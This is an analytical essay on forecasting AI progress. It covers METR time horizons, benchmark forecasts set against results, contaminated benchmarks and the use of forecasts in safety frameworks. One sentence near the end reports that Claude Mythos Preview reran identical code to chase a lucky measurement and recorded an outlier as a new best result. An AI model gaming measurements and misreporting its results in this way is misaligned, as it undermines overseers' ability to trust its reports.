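The sudden jump that some people expected in 2025 did not happen. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that large-scale reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, by METR's estimate at the time. Progress had still sped up, since Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

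By early 2026, the forecasts were too low. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model at the time of the forecast was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised this to a median of 24 hours because the pace might have increased. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. METR staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32.

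Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, ten months before the forecast's target date, Cotra wrote that the software predictions already seemed much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

The error came mostly from the choice of rate. Going from five hours to 24 in about thirteen months requires doubling about every six months. The 131-day rate, which METR published two weeks after Cotra's forecast, would have given more than 40 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 provides weak evidence for the faster rate. Starting from o3's revised horizon of two hours in April 2025, the original seven-month rate implies about five and a half hours for a model released in early February 2026, and the 131-day rate implies about nine and a half. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is closer to the second figure,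 but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both. Time Horizon 1.1 also cannot be used to measure how far off Cotra's median was, because its estimates become unreliable at 16 hours, barely above the bottom of the forecast range.

### Human times and unequal doublings

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Because so much depends on the chart, several critics have re-examined METR's data.

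One weakness is that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong writer, allowed for uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, as expected, because multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

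In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. The logistic formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Frontier models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But the pace did not slow afterwards. The horizon went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

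### Clean tasks and real work

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. METR accepts this, and states in its notes that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored by automatic checks.

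The human times also describe people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

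Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks, but improved at a similar rate on both halves. If that holds in general, messiness makes the forecast dates later without changing the rate of improvement. The evidence is limited because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

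The November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a reason to think AI could improve at different rates on the two kinds of work.

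Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they already do, using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, 80% horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's scale were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the frontier in September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

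A gap in level this large is compatible with METR's caveats. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from another scale, and they fall in a range that METR's 2025 tasks can't measure reliably. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of real requests are too unclear for anyone to fulfil, agents won't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. The slower growth is harder to reconcile with the trend, although four months is a short time over which to measure it.

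## Whether such forecasts give warning in time

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast when frontier agents would "reach critical capability thresholds", so that people could prepare for the effects on society and the economy. They don't recommend any policy or other preparation, and they don't tie any benchmark score to a particular danger. They call the 90% mark an "arbitrary marker of strong performance", and their threshold for RE-Bench is the level of human experts. A government or company that wanted to use the forecasts as a warning would have to decide for itself which score is dangerous. It would also need to know how far to trust the dates, and there are now enough results to check them.

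### The forecasts against the results

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the testing reports they release with new models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench by January 2026, according to Anthropic's system card of November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best RE-Bench score, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table uses the paper's high-elicitation forecasts where available.

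| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best published score by then | Threshold and forecast date (95% interval) | Date crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 90%, March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | not by 23 February 2026 |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 90%, December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1, December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | by November 2025 |

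These scores don't show whether the low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were right, because developers got them with their own scaffolds. To test those forecasts, someone would have to run the models of January 2026 in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. That error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest and equals about three months of progress at the forecast pace. The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, so agents cannot have reached 90% much before the forecast date. Reaching that score any time from then up to September 2027 would fall within the forecast's interval.

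On Cybench, the forecast was 16 points too low, or about six months behind. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 93% in February 2026, according to its system card, ten months before the forecast date and two months before the interval began. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, and if Opus 4.6 had failed the other three, its score would have been 86%. But Anthropic later found that it had marked some successful answers as failures. In its corrected results, which cover 35 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Opus 4.6 scored 100%.

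The RE-Bench forecast had the largest error. The paper's curve does not reach a score of 1.13 until about the middle of 2027, and agents passed the expert level about 13 months earlier than forecast. The date still falls inside the forecast's interval, but only because the interval is so wide. This comparison is also the least exact of the three, because Gemini 3 Pro's score covers five of the seven tasks and the forecast was for agents with little elicitation.

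Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low because they thought reasoning models and better elicitation would speed up progress. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, though it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. On Cybench, better models probably mattered more towards the end. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%, Opus 4.5 scored 82% and Opus 4.6 scored 93%. Since the same company ran all three tests, changes to the scaffold are unlikely to explain such a rise. On RE-Bench, some of the gap must come from elicitation, since the forecast was based on METR's low-elicitation runs. Neither factor explains the result on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

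### Flawed tests and leaked answers

The low scores on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function name the problem description never mentioned, so agents failed if they fixed the problem but gave the function another name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

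If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the forecast of 87% could not have come true. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down. It cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point.

OpenAI's second finding, that models' training data had included some of the problems and their solutions, may explain the disagreement. Such exposure can let models pass tests that nobody could pass from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, all three could reproduce original fixes or the exact wording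 of problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

The faulty tests lower the scores and the leaked solutions raise them, and nobody knows the size of either effect at a given date. An overestimate of 6 points is therefore poor evidence that agents improved more slowly at software engineering than the paper forecast, and a later score above 90% would only weakly confirm the forecast. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which Opus 4.5 scored 52%. Cybench uses problems from public competitions, so memorized solutions may have raised scores there too.

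### How human forecasters did

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 forecasters predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on the same three benchmarks. Most had some experience in AI, and many expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
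| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The people and the fitted curve made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks, which suggests that the errors had little to do with using Elo ratings. People did far better on RE-Bench, but they were predicting the best score under any set-up, which Pimpale and colleagues did not try to predict. They could also use more recent news. Later participants learned from the survey that o3 had reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while Pimpale and colleagues' data included only one result from a reasoning model.

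The forecasters' written explanations give some idea of why they underestimated scores on Cybench. Some assumed the tasks were too hard, without extrapolating the trend in scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. A forecaster of published scores has to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

Expecting faster progress in general would not have fixed these errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Several of the project's staff also took part in the survey. They beat most other forecasters on Cybench but did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had predicted too much progress, according to the AI Futures Project's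 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Turning a date into a warning

Whether an error of ten months matters depends on how long it takes to prepare. A forecast gives useful warning if it concerns a level of capability that would do harm and comes early enough for people to respond before agents reach that level.

Suppose that 90% on Cybench were the dangerous level, and that a safeguard took nine months to build. A planner who relied on the central forecast of December 2026 would start work in March 2026, a month after Opus 4.6 had passed 90%. A more cautious planner who aimed for the early end of the interval, April 2026, would start in July 2025 and finish two months late. To finish in time, a planner would have had to start by May 2025, three months after the paper came out. A safeguard that took more than a year to build would have been late even if work had begun on the day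 of publication.

Updating the forecast would have helped only a little. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in November 2025, well above the forecast curve. At the forecast pace, scores would have risen from there to 90% in about April 2026, giving five months' notice, but Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5.

Planning for the early end of the interval can also mean preparing years early. The interval ran to April 2029, so a company with its safeguard ready by April 2026 might have maintained it for three years before needing it. This is worthwhile if being late is much worse than being early, as it would be for a defence against serious cyberattacks. Since the paper's intervals don't account for the possibility that the trend changes, a cautious planner should prepare for dates somewhat before the interval begins.

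It is harder to choose the capability level that should trigger action. In November 2025, Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic said it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic therefore could not have used a good forecast of Cybench scores to determine when its policy required it to act.

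Opus 4.6 passed 90% on Cybench in February 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic began internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then limited access to a small number of partners who would use the model for defence, and noted that its policy had not required this. Anyone who had planned to start preparing when agents reached 90% would have had a few weeks before Anthropic began using the more dangerous model internally, and about two months before its announcement in April.

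### Forecasts in company policy and European law

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached so far. To make that estimate, a developer has to decide which capabilities matter, a question that Pimpale and colleagues left open. OpenAI has said that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

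Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on a safety margin. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Below each of these, Google sets an alert threshold, low enough that an assessment should trigger the alert before a model reaches the critical level. If capabilities are improving faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the threshold. This approach requires a short-term forecast, because Google has to estimate how far capabilities could rise before the next assessment and set a margin larger than that.

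In Google's November 2025 assessment, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests and none of the 13 in a newer set. It met the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards as a precaution. The alert therefore came at least one model generation before the critical level.

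The same assessment used RE-Bench to test whether the model could speed up or automate AI research. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, which was above the level of human experts but "still substantially below the alert threshold". Google evidently sets that threshold well above expert level, so the paper's forecast of when agents would reach a score of 1 does not predict when they would reach the level that concerns Google.

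### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses a capability trend in its risk assessment. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for such an acceleration. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

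Anthropic plotted its best models' scores against time, fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen model, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had not accelerated, in which case AI could hardly be accelerating it. Anthropic tried three meeting points and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Progress had sped up, but how much was very uncertain, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

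The index could not show what had caused the acceleration, but Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause. The people involved told Anthropic that the gains came from human research done without much help from AI. In a staff survey, people estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic also found that several early reports of the model making a major research contribution on its own were overstated.

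This reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. It reached its conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model". The index reflects the research that produced Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how much the model will speed up the development of its successors. An outside analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raised the possibility that the jump was the start of a faster trend. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5's capabilities in AI research were on the expected trend line and well below those of the company's engineers.

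### Benchmarks as evidence of danger

Critics of this approach object that benchmark scores are weak evidence of real-world harm. On Cybench, for example, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released, and Mythos Preview, which it held back, both scored 100% with the corrected grading. But when given vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test based on the same work.

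Competition challenges like those in Cybench also test skills one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *How good is Mythos?*, points out that real attacks require "chaining dozens of steps together across multiple hosts and network segments". Its simulated attack has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale, which can cover more skills than a single benchmark. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and an attacker must also find the weakness to exploit.

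AI research has a similar gap between benchmark results and real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines. Agents passed the expert level on RE-Bench in 2025, but in April 2026 Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. In one of the failures Anthropic describes, the model reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

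The survey of human forecasters suggests that danger is also harder to predict than scores. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. One such event proves little, since events with a 30% chance are not rare. But many participants said they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI thinks they were wrong.

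Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a score can be useful without measuring harm, because it can show when more expensive tests are necessary. For example, when a new version of a model improves materially on automated benchmarks, Google considers running its early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous capabilities. Google calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm" when discussing biological and similar weapons, and it also draws on expert testing and laboratory trials. A forecast of benchmark scores could help a company decide when to have those trials ready, since they take longer to organise than an automated test.

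A low score is more informative than a high one here. An agent that fails simple hacking challenges is unlikely to manage a complex attack, but success on them doesn't show whether it could. The method therefore works only while models still fail some of the tasks. Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks to rule out a dangerous level of capability, but it no longer can because recent models have passed the thresholds on almost all of them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using the model in daily work. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.
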